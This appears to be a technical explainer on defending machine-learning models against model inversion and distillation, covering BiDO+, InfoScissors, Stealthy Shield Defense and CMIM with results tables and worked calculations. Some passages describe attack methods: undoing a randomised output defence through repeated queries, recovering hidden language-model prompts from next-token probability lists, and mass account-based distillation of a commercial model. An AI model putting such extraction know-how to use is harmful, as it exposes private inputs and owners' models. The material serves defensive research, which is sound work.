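A model that discards everything except what separates its known classes may lose the information it needs to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Unknown-Aware Bilateral Dependency Optimization for Defending Against Model Inversion Attacks* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in BiDO. On low-resolution faces, an ordinary network gave its top label a probability of 0.85 for people it was trained to recognise and 0.26 for strangers. With BiDO and HSIC, these probabilities rose to 0.91 and 0.58. A face-recognition lock that opens whenever confidence is high could therefore let a stranger in. The problem did not appear in a larger network trained on high-resolution faces.

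Their new version, BiDO+, first trains a model with BiDO, then continues training with an extra term computed on auxiliary images of people outside the model's list. This term can be confidence minimisation, which pushes the model towards equal probabilities for every name on these images, or energy regularisation, which separates known and unknown inputs using a score computed from the network's raw outputs. With confidence minimisation, the share of strangers mistaken for known people fell by 55% compared with BiDO using HSIC, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known people.

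Confidence minimisation also made the models harder to invert. In one test it reduced attack accuracy from 77.0% to 31.1% at similar test accuracy. Peng and colleagues suggest that this happens because an attacker's generated faces are unfamiliar inputs, so the model assigns them lower confidence and the attacker's search has less signal to follow. Confidence minimisation helped even without BiDO, with no significant effect on test accuracy, so part of the improvement does not come from penalising dependence.

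The paper also retests plain BiDO against newer attacks. On high-resolution faces, BiDO with COCO lowered attack accuracy from 90.5% to 55.4%, while test accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.1%. BiDO performed about as well on these faces as TL-DMI, the defence that limits how many parameters train on private data, but no better than TL-DMI on low-resolution faces. BiDO+ beat TL-DMI in most low-resolution tests.

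#### Can the dependence fall without losing accuracy?

A new theorem states that a network with more hidden units than the task needs can reduce d(X,Z) without losing accuracy. The proof fills the extra units with random noise, which the final layer ignores.

This construction lowers the measured dependence without hiding anything. If Z_in holds the useful units and ε is independent noise, then I(X; Z_in, ε) = I(X; Z_in). With a Gaussian kernel, the noise multiplies HSIC by a constant below 1, but an attacker who can read the layer can ignore the noisy units, just as the final layer does. The theorem shows that the training objective can be satisfied, but it does not show that the layer leaks less.

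### Split deployment

An information penalty suits split deployment better than it suits a released classifier, because the attacker in split deployment wants to recover the particular input behind a given set of activations.

At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Duan, Sun and colleagues, in *Reimagining Mutual Information for Defense against Data Leakage in Collaborative Inference*, presented InfoScissors, which they had circulated in 2023 as *PrivaScissors*. They consider a network in three parts. The device runs the first layers and sends the activations Z₁ to the server. The server runs the middle layers and returns the activations Z₂, from which the device computes the prediction. (They write r and z for Z₁ and Z₂.) The server follows the protocol but tries to learn both the input and the prediction, which might be a patient's diagnosis. The training objective therefore has two penalties:

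minimise (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)·E[loss] + λ₁·I(X;Z₁) + λ₂·I(Y;Z₂)

#### The estimator

To estimate these terms, Duan and colleagues use the contrastive log-ratio upper bound from *CLUB* (2020). For the input, it is

CLUB = E[log p(x|z)] over true pairs − E[log p(x|z)] over mismatched pairs

If activations reveal their input, the true photograph is much more probable given its activations than a randomly chosen one, so the difference between their average log-probabilities is large. This difference is an upper bound on the mutual information, which is E[log p(x|z)] − E[log p(x)] over true pairs. Subtracting the mutual information from the difference leaves D(P(X)P(Z) ‖ P(X,Z)), a KL divergence, which is never negative.

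Nobody knows p(x|z) for photographs, so Duan and colleagues train a generator g that reconstructs the photograph from the activations. They assume that x is Gaussian around g(z) with variance 1, which turns the estimate into a comparison of squared errors:

estimate = ½ · average( ‖x_random − g(z)‖² − ‖x_true − g(z)‖² )

For each batch, the device updates the generator to reconstruct better, then updates the network to make reconstruction worse. In effect, the network trains against a simulated inversion attack. *InfoDecom* (2025) uses the same kind of penalty after removing some visual detail from the image.

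With a learned generator, the estimate is an upper bound only if the generator is good enough. A generator that ignores the activations makes the same error on average for true and random photographs, so the estimate is zero no matter how much the activations reveal.

#### The criticism of variational-bottleneck methods

Duan and colleagues object that pulling Z towards a fixed Gaussian, as MID does, removes information about the label as well as the input. They add that MID's bound uses p(z|x), whereas an attacker needs p(x|z). Their penalty targets only information that helps reconstruct the input.

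The first objection is fair, but MID's bound always holds. InfoScissors gives up that guarantee to get a penalty closer to the attack. The InfoScissors theorem on the attacker's minimum reconstruction error includes the gap between the generator and the true p(x|z), which the owner can't measure.

#### Results

The experiments used the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets, with only one convolutional layer running on the device before it sent out the activations. Duan and colleagues compared reconstructions with the original images by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. InfoScissors kept SSIM below 0.2 while losing less than 3 percentage points of test accuracy. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, the competing defences lost more than 10 points without protecting the images as well.

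For predictions, an attacker who trained a classifier on the server's activations did no better than random guessing on CIFAR-10, and the model lost less than half a point of accuracy. Z₂ must still carry substantial information about the label, because the device computes its prediction from Z₂ and so I(Y;Z₂) is at least I(Y;Ŷ). By Fano's inequality, 76% accuracy on ten equally common classes requires at least 1.77 of the 3.32 bits in the label. The attacker could not extract this information with 40 labelled images, but one with more labelled images or the device's final layers might succeed.

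Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Breakable Is Privacy*, retested these defences with attackers who trained an image generator on about 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The device ran the first two blocks of a small convolutional network:

| Defence | Test accuracy | Estimated I(X;Z), on a scale from 0 to 1 | SSIM of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.3% | 0.057 | 0.999 |
| MID | 81.5% | 0.058 | 0.997 |
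| BiDO with HSIC | 84.1% | 0.043 | 0.875 |
| InfoScissors | 83.5% | 0.055 | 0.995 |
| SiftFunnel | 85.5% | 0.017 | 0.542 |

InfoScissors barely changed the reconstructions. On this network it did block an attack that searches for the input by gradient descent, but it did not block that attack on a ResNet-18. The size of the attacker's image collection probably explains part of the difference from the 2024 results, though Duan and colleagues report that their defence also held when the attacker had more than 40 images.

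The paper's own method, SiftFunnel, penalises another dependence measure (distance correlation) and narrows the last layer on the device. When the attacker knew more about the device's network, SSIM rose to 0.765. Liu and colleagues also found that BiDO was very sensitive to the kernel width, and they found no setting that balanced accuracy and protection on the ResNet-18.

#### Depth

An owner could instead run more layers on the device. I(X;Z) never rises with depth, but it may stay the same. Liu and colleagues found that estimated I(X;Z) and reconstruction quality both fell with depth in a plain convolutional network tested on CIFAR-10. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slowed the fall.

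*Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, shows that splitting a network at a deep layer does not always protect the input. Attackers accurately reconstructed images from the sixth and final layer of a vision transformer, because each layer keeps a separate set of activations for every patch of the image. Resistance depended on whether the activations had begun to cluster by class, measured by their average squared distance from the class centre. Splitting networks after this transition raised the reconstruction error more than fourfold compared with an early split, without adding a penalty to the loss, but the device has to run more of the network.

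### Why a lower bound can't certify low leakage

The information estimates in *How Breakable Is Privacy* come from MINE, the mutual information neural estimator. MINE trains a network T to give high scores to true pairs of inputs and activations and low scores to mismatched pairs, using the inequality

I(X;Z) ≥ E[T(x,z)] over true pairs − log E[e^T(x,z)] over mismatched pairs

Any T gives a valid lower bound, and a T that always returns zero gives a bound of zero. A low bound can therefore mean either that the activations reveal little or that T is poor at telling pairs apart. An upper bound of 2 bits, by contrast, means the true leakage is at most 2 bits.

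In the undefended networks, MINE estimated mutual information at 0.057 for the convolutional network and 0.972 for the ResNet-18, yet attackers reconstructed images from both almost perfectly, with an SSIM of 0.999. The convolutional network's low estimate was therefore not evidence of privacy.

Training T longer doesn't fully solve this. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proves that a lower bound that holds with high confidence for every distribution can't be larger than roughly the logarithm of the number of samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives the limit as ln N for N samples, which is 11 nats, or about 16 bits, for 60,000 images. Even if a layer carried 5,000 bits about each image, the bound would be at most about 16 bits.

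The standard upper bound on mutual information requires the conditional density p(z|x), whereas most lower bounds require no densities (*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, 2019). An owner can supply p(z|x) by adding noise from a known distribution, as MID does.

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, take this route for split deployment. The device adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σₚ to its activations. If the activations before noise follow a mixture of Gaussian clusters with weights πᵢ and covariances Σᵢ, then, in nats,

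I(X;Z) ≤ Σᵢ πᵢ · [ −ln πᵢ + ½ ln( |Σᵢ + Σₚ| / |Σₚ| ) ]

The first part penalises revealing which cluster the input belongs to. The second grows with the spread of each cluster relative to the noise, so training can reduce it by tightening the clusters without moving their centres closer together.

They also prove what a limit on leakage means for reconstruction. For an image with d pixel values, no attacker can achieve an average squared error per value below

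(1/2πe) · exp( 2H(X|Z)/d )

Here H(X|Z) is the continuous version of conditional entropy, also in nats. Each extra bit of leakage per pixel value divides this minimum error by four. Adding the bound to existing defences as a training term improved their resistance to inversion by 12.9% to 48.2% on average. The guarantee depends on the activations following the assumed mixture. Calculating the minimum error also requires H(X), which nobody knows for photographs, so an owner can calculate only the factor by which a given amount of leakage lowers it.

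## Penalising only what goes beyond the label

MID's penalty counts the name as leakage, even though the model is supposed to reveal it. *Stealthy Shield Defense* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises I(X;Ŷ|Y), which is what the output reveals about the photograph to someone who already knows the person's name.

### The conditional penalty

In the chain Y → X → Ŷ, the output holds nothing further about the name once the photograph is known. The chain rule therefore splits I(X;Ŷ) into I(Ŷ;Y) and I(X;Ŷ|Y), which makes the conditional penalty a difference:

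I(X;Ŷ|Y) = I(X;Ŷ) − I(Ŷ;Y)

*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) derives the same identity for internal states. For the four photographs, it gives:

| The model returns | I(X;Ŷ) | I(Ŷ;Y) | I(X;Ŷ\|Y) | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the right name every time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0% |
| the right name with probability 0.9 | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 10% |
| "Alice" for three of the four photographs | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.5 bits | 25% |
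| "Alice" every time | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| the other person's name every time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 100% |

Conditioning on the label reduces the penalty to zero for a model that is always right, as intended. The penalty is also zero for a constant model and for one that always gives the wrong name.

Zhuang and colleagues argue that minimising the conditional penalty lowers I(X;Ŷ) and raises I(Ŷ;Y), which would improve both privacy and utility. But the penalty equals I(X;Ŷ) − I(Ŷ;Y), so minimising it guarantees only that this difference shrinks. If a model that outputs the right name is changed to output a constant, both terms fall by 1 bit and the penalty stays at zero. In information bottleneck notation, the conditional penalty corresponds to λ = 1, the weight at which the useful model and the constant model tie when the photograph determines the name. Something else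 therefore has to make the model accurate, such as the classification loss or a limit on how far the outputs can move.

### One answer per class

By definition, I(X;Ŷ|Y) is the average of log₂ (P(Ŷ|X,Y)/P(Ŷ|Y)), and P(Ŷ|X,Y) equals P(Ŷ|X) because the model computes its output from the photograph alone. P(Ŷ|X) is the model's list of output probabilities for one photograph, and P(Ŷ|Y) is the average of those lists over all photographs with the same true name. So

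I(X;Ŷ|Y) = E[ D( P(Ŷ|X) ‖ P(Ŷ|Y) ) ]

The conditional penalty is the average KL divergence of each output from the mean output for its class. It is zero exactly when the model gives all photographs of the same person the same probabilities.

If an owner pushes a penalty on I(X;Ŷ) to its minimum, the model gives every input the same answer and is useless. The conditional penalty can reach its minimum while the model still gives each class its own answer, so the model can remain accurate.

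Yang, Hamidi and colleagues (2023) introduced this class-mean reading in *Conditional Mutual Information Constrained Deep Learning for Classification* to study accuracy, not privacy. For 18 networks trained on ImageNet, they divided the conditional mutual information by a measure of how far apart the outputs for different classes were. The correlation between this ratio and the error rate was 0.99. Training networks with a limit on the ratio made them more accurate and more resistant to deliberately altered images. Others use conditional mutual information to control how easily someone can copy a model.

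So concentrated outputs and high accuracy go together, which suits an owner who cares about utility. But it also means that a low conditional penalty is a doubtful sign of privacy, because Wang and colleagues found that more accurate models were easier to invert.

### Stealthy Shield Defense

Stealthy Shield Defense (SSD) doesn't retrain the model. It changes the output probabilities after the network has computed them. Call the original probabilities f. For each query, the algorithm does the following:

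1. It draws a label y at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(fᵢ/T). T is a temperature, and a higher T makes the draw more even.
2. It looks up q, the mean output for class y, which the owner has already computed on validation images. Training images would give a misleading mean because the model has overfitted to them.
3. It computes the entropy of f, H(f), and sets a distortion limit of ε·H(f).
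4. It releases the probabilities p that are closest to q, as measured by D(p‖q), among those whose total absolute difference from f is within the limit.

Step 1 draws one class at random because this takes much less time than computing the exact penalty for an input. That penalty averages the divergence over every class the input might belong to, so the work grows with the square of the number of classes. The single draw estimates the same average, provided that it reflects the true class probabilities.

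The limit in step 3 depends on entropy because a confident output has little information beyond the label to remove. An output of 0.98 for one name and 0.01 for each of two others has an entropy of 0.11 nats. An output of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.90 nats, so the algorithm can change it about eight times as much.

#### The convex problem

Step 4 is a convex optimisation problem because D(p‖q) is a convex function of p and the allowed values of p form a convex set. Any local minimum is therefore the global one.

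The solution follows from the ratio pᵢ/qᵢ for each label. Moving a little probability from the label with the highest ratio to the label with the lowest reduces the divergence fastest. The algorithm keeps doing this until it reaches the limit. Labels that start too high come down to a shared ratio b, labels that start too low rise to a shared ratio a, and labels in between stay where they are:

pᵢ = min( max(fᵢ, a·qᵢ), b·qᵢ ), with a < 1 < b

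This is called water-filling because the lowest labels fill up first, like the deepest parts of a pool. If q is within the limit, the algorithm releases q. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, the added computation was 2.5% to 7.4% of the networks' running time.

#### Three names by hand

Suppose a model that classifies photographs as Alice, Bob or Chris gives one photograph the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In this example, T = 0.1 and ε = 0.35, the settings Zhuang and colleagues chose for CelebA.

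The weights for the draw are e⁶, e³ and e¹, so the algorithm draws Alice 94.7% of the time, Bob 4.7% and Chris 0.6%. The distortion limit is 0.35 × 0.898 = 0.314. Probability that moves counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so at most 0.157 can move.

Say the algorithm draws Alice, whose mean output is 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04:

| | Alice | Bob | Chris |
|---|---|---|---|
| original f | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
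| class mean q | 0.900 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| ratio f/q | 0.67 | 5 | 2.5 |
| released p | 0.757 | 0.146 | 0.097 |

Bob has the highest ratio, so Bob loses probability first. Taking away 0.15 brings Bob's ratio down to 2.5, the same as Chris's. The remaining 0.007 comes from Bob and Chris in proportion, and Alice receives all 0.157. The divergence from Alice's mean falls from 0.48 bits to 0.12.

If the algorithm draws Bob, with a mean output of 0.06 for Alice, 0.90 for Bob and 0.04 for Chris, it moves 0.157 from Alice to Bob and releases 0.443, 0.457 and 0.1, which makes Bob the top label. An attacker who sees only the top label would get "Bob" for this photograph about once in 21 queries.

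#### Images that the model can't place

The algorithm is less likely to draw Alice when there are many names, because even a name with a probability of zero has a weight of e⁰ = 1. In a model with 1,000 names, it would draw Alice only about 28% of the time for the same photograph.

The extreme case is an image that looks like nobody, with its probability spread evenly over 1,000 names. Its entropy is 6.9 nats, so the distortion limit is 2.4, which exceeds the largest possible distance between two sets of probabilities (2). The algorithm picks a name at random and releases the mean output for that name. A stranger would therefore get a random identity, with the confidence typical of a real match.

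This probably explains much of the defence's strength, because an attacker's search starts from generated faces that the model doesn't recognise. It could also be a problem for a system that has to reject strangers. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in three other defences, including BiDO, but did not test SSD. Average confidence on strangers' faces was 0.42 for an undefended network and between 0.60 and 0.90 for the defended ones. Among networks trained with the same defence at different strengths, those with higher confidence on strangers had lower attack accuracy.

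### The tests on faces

Zhuang and colleagues tested SSD on 1,000 people from CelebA and 530 from FaceScrub, using 64 × 64-pixel images. The attackers could only query the model. Mirror and C2FMI, which search with genetic algorithms, had access to all the probabilities. BREP, which moves its candidates away from the boundary between names, and LOKT, which trains surrogate models, had access to only the top label. Each attack produced five images for each of 100 people, and a separate classifier checked whether they showed the right person.

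Two of the four main rivals are MID and BiDO. Negative label smoothing trains with a target slightly above 1 for the right name and slightly below 0 for the others. TL is the defence that limits how many parameters train on the private data. Zhuang and colleagues tuned the defences to similar accuracy on validation images. These are the results for a large network, IR-152, on CelebA:

| Defence | Test accuracy | Mirror (soft-label) | C2FMI (soft-label) | BREP (hard-label) | LOKT (hard-label) |
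|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.1% | 18.0% | 5.8% | 26.8% | 50.2% |
| MID | 86.8% | 17.8% | 1.2% | 20.8% | 32.4% |
| BiDO | 86.6% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.4% | 30.8% |
| negative label smoothing | 86.9% | 9.0% | 1.8% | 19.4% | 33.6% |
| TL | 86.5% | 13.6% | 2.8% | 20.2% | 43.0% |
| SSD | 87.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

And for the same type of network on FaceScrub:

| Defence | Test accuracy | Mirror (soft-label) | C2FMI (soft-label) | BREP (hard-label) | LOKT (hard-label) |
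|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.2% | 55.2% | 19.6% | 50.6% | 90.2% |
| MID | 95.5% | 38.0% | 0.2% | 36.2% | 61.8% |
| BiDO | 95.3% | 34.4% | 13.2% | 33.6% | 82.2% |
| negative label smoothing | 95.6% | 45.8% | 13.6% | 36.0% | 84.8% |
| TL | 95.8% | 39.2% | 7.0% | 30.4% | 91.6% |
| SSD | 97.0% | 32.2% | 1.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |

SSD had the highest test accuracy of any defence on both datasets, though it still lost five points on CelebA. Its advantage was largest against the hard-label attacks. SSD cut LOKT's attack accuracy on FaceScrub from 90.2% to 15.8%, while no other defence got it below 61.8%. Against Mirror on FaceScrub, SSD was only about two points better than BiDO.

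RLBMI, a soft-label attack that uses reinforcement learning, gave similar results on CelebA. Its attack accuracy was 44% with no defence, 24% with either BiDO or negative label smoothing, and 21% with SSD. The test used one image per person, so the gap between SSD and the other two defences is three images.

#### Where a rival did better

Zhuang and colleagues write that SSD was the best defence throughout, but their tables contain exceptions. MID did better against the C2FMI attack on FaceScrub, allowing one successful reconstruction in 500 while SSD allowed eight. Purifier, which defends against membership inference by rewriting the output probabilities with a second network, did better than SSD against C2FMI on CelebA (0.6% versus 1.2%). Purifier did far worse than SSD against hard-label attacks (40.2% versus 1.2% for LOKT).

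*From Head to Tail* (2025) suggests that MID's result comes from the random noise it adds whenever the model answers, because this noise disturbs black-box searches that have no gradients to follow. This can't be the whole explanation, since Mirror also searches without gradients and MID barely slowed it down on CelebA.

#### Where a defence did worse than none

Some defences made attacks more accurate. On VGG-16, a smaller network trained on FaceScrub, the accuracy of the Mirror attack rose from 29.0% with no defence to 34.6% with MID, and that of C2FMI rose from 12.8% to 15.6% with negative label smoothing.

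The largest effect came in a test with images of 224 × 224 pixels. The Mirror attack succeeded 32% of the time against the undefended network, 37% against both MID and BiDO, 64% against TL, and only 17% against SSD. The test covered only 20 people, so small differences mean little, but the doubled success rate against TL is hard to attribute to chance.

Most of the evidence for SSD comes from small images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* notes that researchers have tested most black-box attacks at low resolution, where some outperformed white-box attacks, and expects white-box attacks to be stronger at high resolution. SSD does nothing against white-box attacks, since an attacker with the weights can read the probabilities before SSD changes them.

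#### A test on irises

*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* includes an outside test of SSD on iris recognition, with 150 people. It counts an attack as successful only if both the target model and an independent classifier recognise the person. On the full-precision network, SSD barely changed BREP's success rate (66.0% to 65.3%) and reduced RLBMI's from 90.7% to 82.7%, while test accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.0%.

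The defence worked much better on networks that stored their numbers at lower precision and had been adjusted with ordinary label smoothing, which makes outputs less confident. On one of these, BREP's success fell from 63.3% to 37.3%, while accuracy fell by about five points. The difference arises because the entropy rule limits how much SSD can change a confident network's outputs. With ε = 0.1, SSD changed the top label for 0.26% of validation images on the full-precision network and about 5% on the smoothed ones. On another low-precision network, however, adding SSD raised RLBMI's success from 81.3% to 88.0%.

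#### Did the penalty do the work?

The hard-label results raise doubt about whether SSD works for the reason its theory gives. The undefended FaceScrub network was 98.2% accurate over 530 names. By the same argument as Fano's inequality, its top label can reveal at most 0.3 bits about a real photograph beyond the true name. A conditional penalty therefore had almost nothing to remove from that label, yet LOKT reconstructed 90.2% of its targets.

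The penalty averages over real photographs, whereas LOKT learns from the labels the model gives to generated images. SSD therefore probably works against LOKT mostly because the model mislabels unfamiliar images. Zhuang and colleagues don't report I(X;Ŷ|Y) before and after the defence, but they show two-dimensional plots in which the outputs form tighter clusters.

### Attackers who know the defence

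Zhuang and colleagues discuss an adaptive attack in an appendix but do not run it. The attacker sends the same image many times, counts how often each version of the output comes back, and works out the original probabilities from the frequencies.

In the example with three names, the versions for Alice and Bob come back 94.7% and 4.7% of the time. Because the draw uses exp(fᵢ/T), the difference between their original probabilities is

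0.1 × ln(0.947/0.047) = 0.3

The same calculation for Alice and Chris gives 0.5. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they must be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the attacker has undone the defence. The attacker would need thousands of queries to see the rare version for Chris often enough.

Zhuang and colleagues propose to block this by seeding the random draw with a hash of the image, so that the same image always gets the same answer. An attacker could respond by changing the image very slightly, so they also suggest locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar images the same hash. They tested neither measure.

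The lack of tests against adaptive attacks is a serious gap, because these attacks often defeat defences in this field. When Smith and colleagues adjusted a white-box attack on FaceScrub, its accuracy against negative label smoothing rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. They did not attack SSD.

### One drawn label and the full list of probabilities

A soft-label attacker sees all the output probabilities, f(X), and not just the single label Ŷ drawn from them. By the data-processing inequality,

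I(X;Ŷ|Y) ≤ I(X;f(X)|Y)

The penalty can be much smaller than the information the outputs reveal beyond the name. When Alice's two photographs get probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, and Bob's follow the same pattern, the class mean is 0.9 and the average divergence from it is 0.02 bits. Anyone who sees the full list can tell the two photographs apart, so it reveals 1 bit beyond the name, about 50 times what the penalty measures.

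If the two probabilities are 0.9001 and 0.8999, the penalty is less than a ten-millionth of a bit, but the list still reveals 1 bit. Near the class mean, the penalty shrinks with the square of the gap, while the information in the list stays the same until rounding removes the gap. Only a penalty of exactly zero guarantees that the list reveals nothing beyond the class.

The list can therefore be revealing despite a small penalty when the owner releases precise, noise-free numbers for many labels. With 1,000 labels, a drawn label carries at most 10 bits, while a list rounded to four decimal places can hold about 4,800 bits.

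The penalty is also easy to lower without hiding anything. Dividing the network's raw scores by a temperature of 0.2 before converting them to probabilities changes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 to 0.9999996 and 0.9998. This lowers the penalty from 0.02 bits to less than 0.0001 bits, but the change is invertible, so the list carries as much information as before.

Such a rescaling can still change how well a particular attack works. When Zhang and colleagues softened the outputs of defended face-recognition networks, white-box attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%, while every top label and the test accuracy of about 94% stayed the same. Sharpening an undefended network's outputs lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%. The information in the list stayed the same, at least before rounding, but the rescaling changed how easily the attacker's search could use it.

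Zhuang and colleagues use the drawn label because they can calculate its penalty directly. SSD does remove information from the list when the distortion limit is large enough to reach the class mean, because it releases the same numbers for every image with the same drawn label. For confident outputs the limit is close to zero, so SSD releases the list almost unchanged. A drawn label reveals least for these outputs, so a low penalty guarantees least for them.

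The full list of probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next token, or word fragment, can reveal a lot about its prompt. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tried to recover hidden prompts from these lists. Llama 2 Chat has 32,000 tokens, so one drawn token carries at most 15 bits. From the full list at a single step, their method recovered 24% of the prompts word for word. With 64 steps it recovered 51%, compared with 21% for an earlier method that uses only generated text.

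The method works because a language model computes its probabilities from its last internal state, which contains far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. A few thousand of the probabilities are enough to recover that state, up to a fixed linear transformation. An owner who releases the full list of probabilities therefore in effect releases that state too, whatever the penalty on a sampled token. Nazir and colleagues recover the input behind an output rather than training data, so their result applies most directly to owners who need to keep inputs private.

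## Making a model's outputs less useful for copying it

A company that sells access to a model may worry less about exposing its training data than about a competitor copying the model's abilities. The usual way to copy a model is distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) cites a campaign that Anthropic disclosed, in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

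Two recent defences use conditional mutual information, I(X;Ŷ|Y), to measure what a student can learn. It equals the average divergence of a model's outputs from the mean output for their class. One defence retrains an image classifier, and the other adds a matrix to the end of a language model.

### Why probabilities teach more than labels

A label names one class, while a list of probabilities also ranks the wrong answers. If a model gives a photograph of Alice probabilities of 0.90 for Alice, 0.08 for Bob and 0.02 for Chris, a student model trained on this output learns that the face looks more like Bob's than Chris's. Researchers call this extra information dark knowledge. According to *Caliber* (2026), it lets someone copying the model train a good student with far fewer queries than they would need with labels alone.

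Probabilities can even reveal facts the copier never asked about. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) trained teachers to memorise a fixed set of inputs and labels, then gave students the teacher's probabilities for only some of the inputs. The students learned a non-trivial amount about the labels of the remaining inputs.

This works only if the wrong answers get enough probability to matter. Ullah and Khojasteh trained students on the outputs of a classifier for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. Students trained on probabilities were 47.34% accurate, and those trained on top labels were 47.01% accurate. The classifier was so confident that it typically gave the 99 wrong classes a combined probability of about 0.6%. After the researchers softened the outputs, the advantage of training on probabilities was 4.7 points.

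A copier who can see the probabilities can soften them without the owner's help. The method is to raise each one to a power α and rescale the list so that it adds up to 1:

P^α[i] = P[i]^α / Σⱼ P[j]^α

This is the same as dividing the network's raw scores, or logits, by a temperature T = 1/α. With α = 0.25, probabilities of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 become 0.618, 0.217 and 0.165.

### The meaning of "undistillable"

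Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025), in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information*, call a model distillable for a given student if some distillation method makes that student more accurate than training it on its own with label smoothing does. They call a model undistillable if no method that uses only its outputs does this for any student.

Label smoothing replaces each correct label with a slightly softer target. With 100 classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 0.901 for the right class and 0.001 for each of the others. Ye and colleagues chose label smoothing as a baseline because distillation at a very high temperature amounts to the same thing, and because a copier who can do better without the teacher has no reason to use it.

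The definition of an undistillable model assumes that the copier already has a labelled dataset, because the baseline student learns from correct labels. Someone with only unlabelled images could still gain a lot from such a model by using its top predictions as labels.

The definition also covers every possible distillation method and student, so an experiment can refute a claim of undistillability but can't prove it. *Undistillable* (2021) made such a claim for the "nasty teacher", a network trained to keep its top answers right while making its other probabilities as different as possible from a normal network's. The claim did not last, because *Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) found ways to increase what students learn from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63%.

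### How CMIM trains a model

If a teacher gives almost the same probabilities for every image in a class, its outputs are little more than one fixed soft label per class. Learning from them is then much like label smoothing. Ye and colleagues therefore penalise the spread of outputs within each class. Their method, CMIM (for "conditional mutual information minimized"), solves

minimise E[ loss(Y, f(X)) ] + λ · max_α I(X;Ŷ^α|Y)

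The loss is cross-entropy, and Ŷ^α is a label drawn from the outputs after rescaling with the power α. The maximum is over all powers from 0 to a limit β. Each class has its own power, because a copier could rescale the classes differently.

#### Why the maximum is needed

Suppose a model gives Alice probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.999 for her two photographs, with the rest going to Bob. Without rescaling, the conditional mutual information for Alice is about 0.0003 bits, so an ordinary penalty would be close to zero. Rescaling with α = 0.25 changes the probabilities to 0.91 and 0.85 and raises the information to about 0.006 bits, 20 times as much.

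The information disappears as α approaches zero, because every output approaches equal probabilities. It also disappears at very large α, where confident outputs approach certainty. It peaks in between, at an α between 0.25 and 0.75 for three randomly chosen classes of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100.

A network can lower the ordinary penalty by sharpening its outputs without revealing any less. Taking the maximum over α also prevents this, because a smaller α undoes the sharpening and so the maximum does not fall.

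When the power varies between classes, Ŷ^α depends on the true label directly as well as through the image. The chain Y → X → Ŷ then no longer holds, so the conditional penalty no longer equals I(X;Ŷ) − I(Ŷ;Y), though it is still the average divergence from the class mean.

#### Approximating the maximum

Training can't easily search a continuous range of powers at every step. Ye and colleagues instead draw N powers at random and, for each class, compute

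max ≈ (1/ω) · ln[ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(ω·Iᵢ) ]

Here Iᵢ is the conditional mutual information at the i-th power. The exponential gives the largest values most of the weight. For example, if three powers give 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 nats, the formula gives 0.31 at ω = 1, close to the average, and 0.46 at ω = 25. The result approaches 0.5 as ω grows, but training often failed numerically above ω = 30.

The accuracy of this approximation may not matter much. In a test with a VGG-16 teacher, the student's accuracy stayed between 72.52% and 72.67% for every ω from 1 to 30. The baseline was 72.65%, and results for this kind of student varied by about 0.2 points from run to run.

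#### Alternating updates

Each Iᵢ depends on the mean output of a whole class, which changes whenever the weights change and is awkward to compute in parallel. Ye and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that the mean is the distribution with the smallest average divergence from the outputs:

I(X;Ŷ^α|Y=y) = min_Q E[ D( f(X)^α ‖ Q ) | Y=y ]

They keep a separate Q for each class and power, and alternate between updating Q and updating the network:

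1. At the start of each round of training, draw N powers.
2. For each batch, sample some training images from each class and set each Q to the average of their rescaled outputs.
3. Hold every Q fixed and take one gradient step on the weights, using the cross-entropy plus the penalty.

Steps 2 and 3 repeat for every batch. Training takes slightly longer than with cross-entropy alone.

### The tests of CMIM

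Ye and colleagues ran seven distillation methods against each protected teacher, including four designed to copy models whose owners don't cooperate. The table gives the test accuracy of the best student for each teacher. For comparison, it includes the stingy teacher, a rival defence that keeps only a tenth of each list of outputs.

| Dataset | Teacher → student | Label smoothing alone | Best copy of CMIM | Best copy of stingy teacher |
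|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 → VGG-11 | 71.94% | 71.87% | 72.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 → ShuffleNetV2 | 72.65% | 72.53% | 72.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → VGG-11 | 71.94% | 71.86% | 72.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 78.76% | 78.64% | 79.02% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-34 → ResNet-18 | 63.56% | 63.28% | 64.12% |
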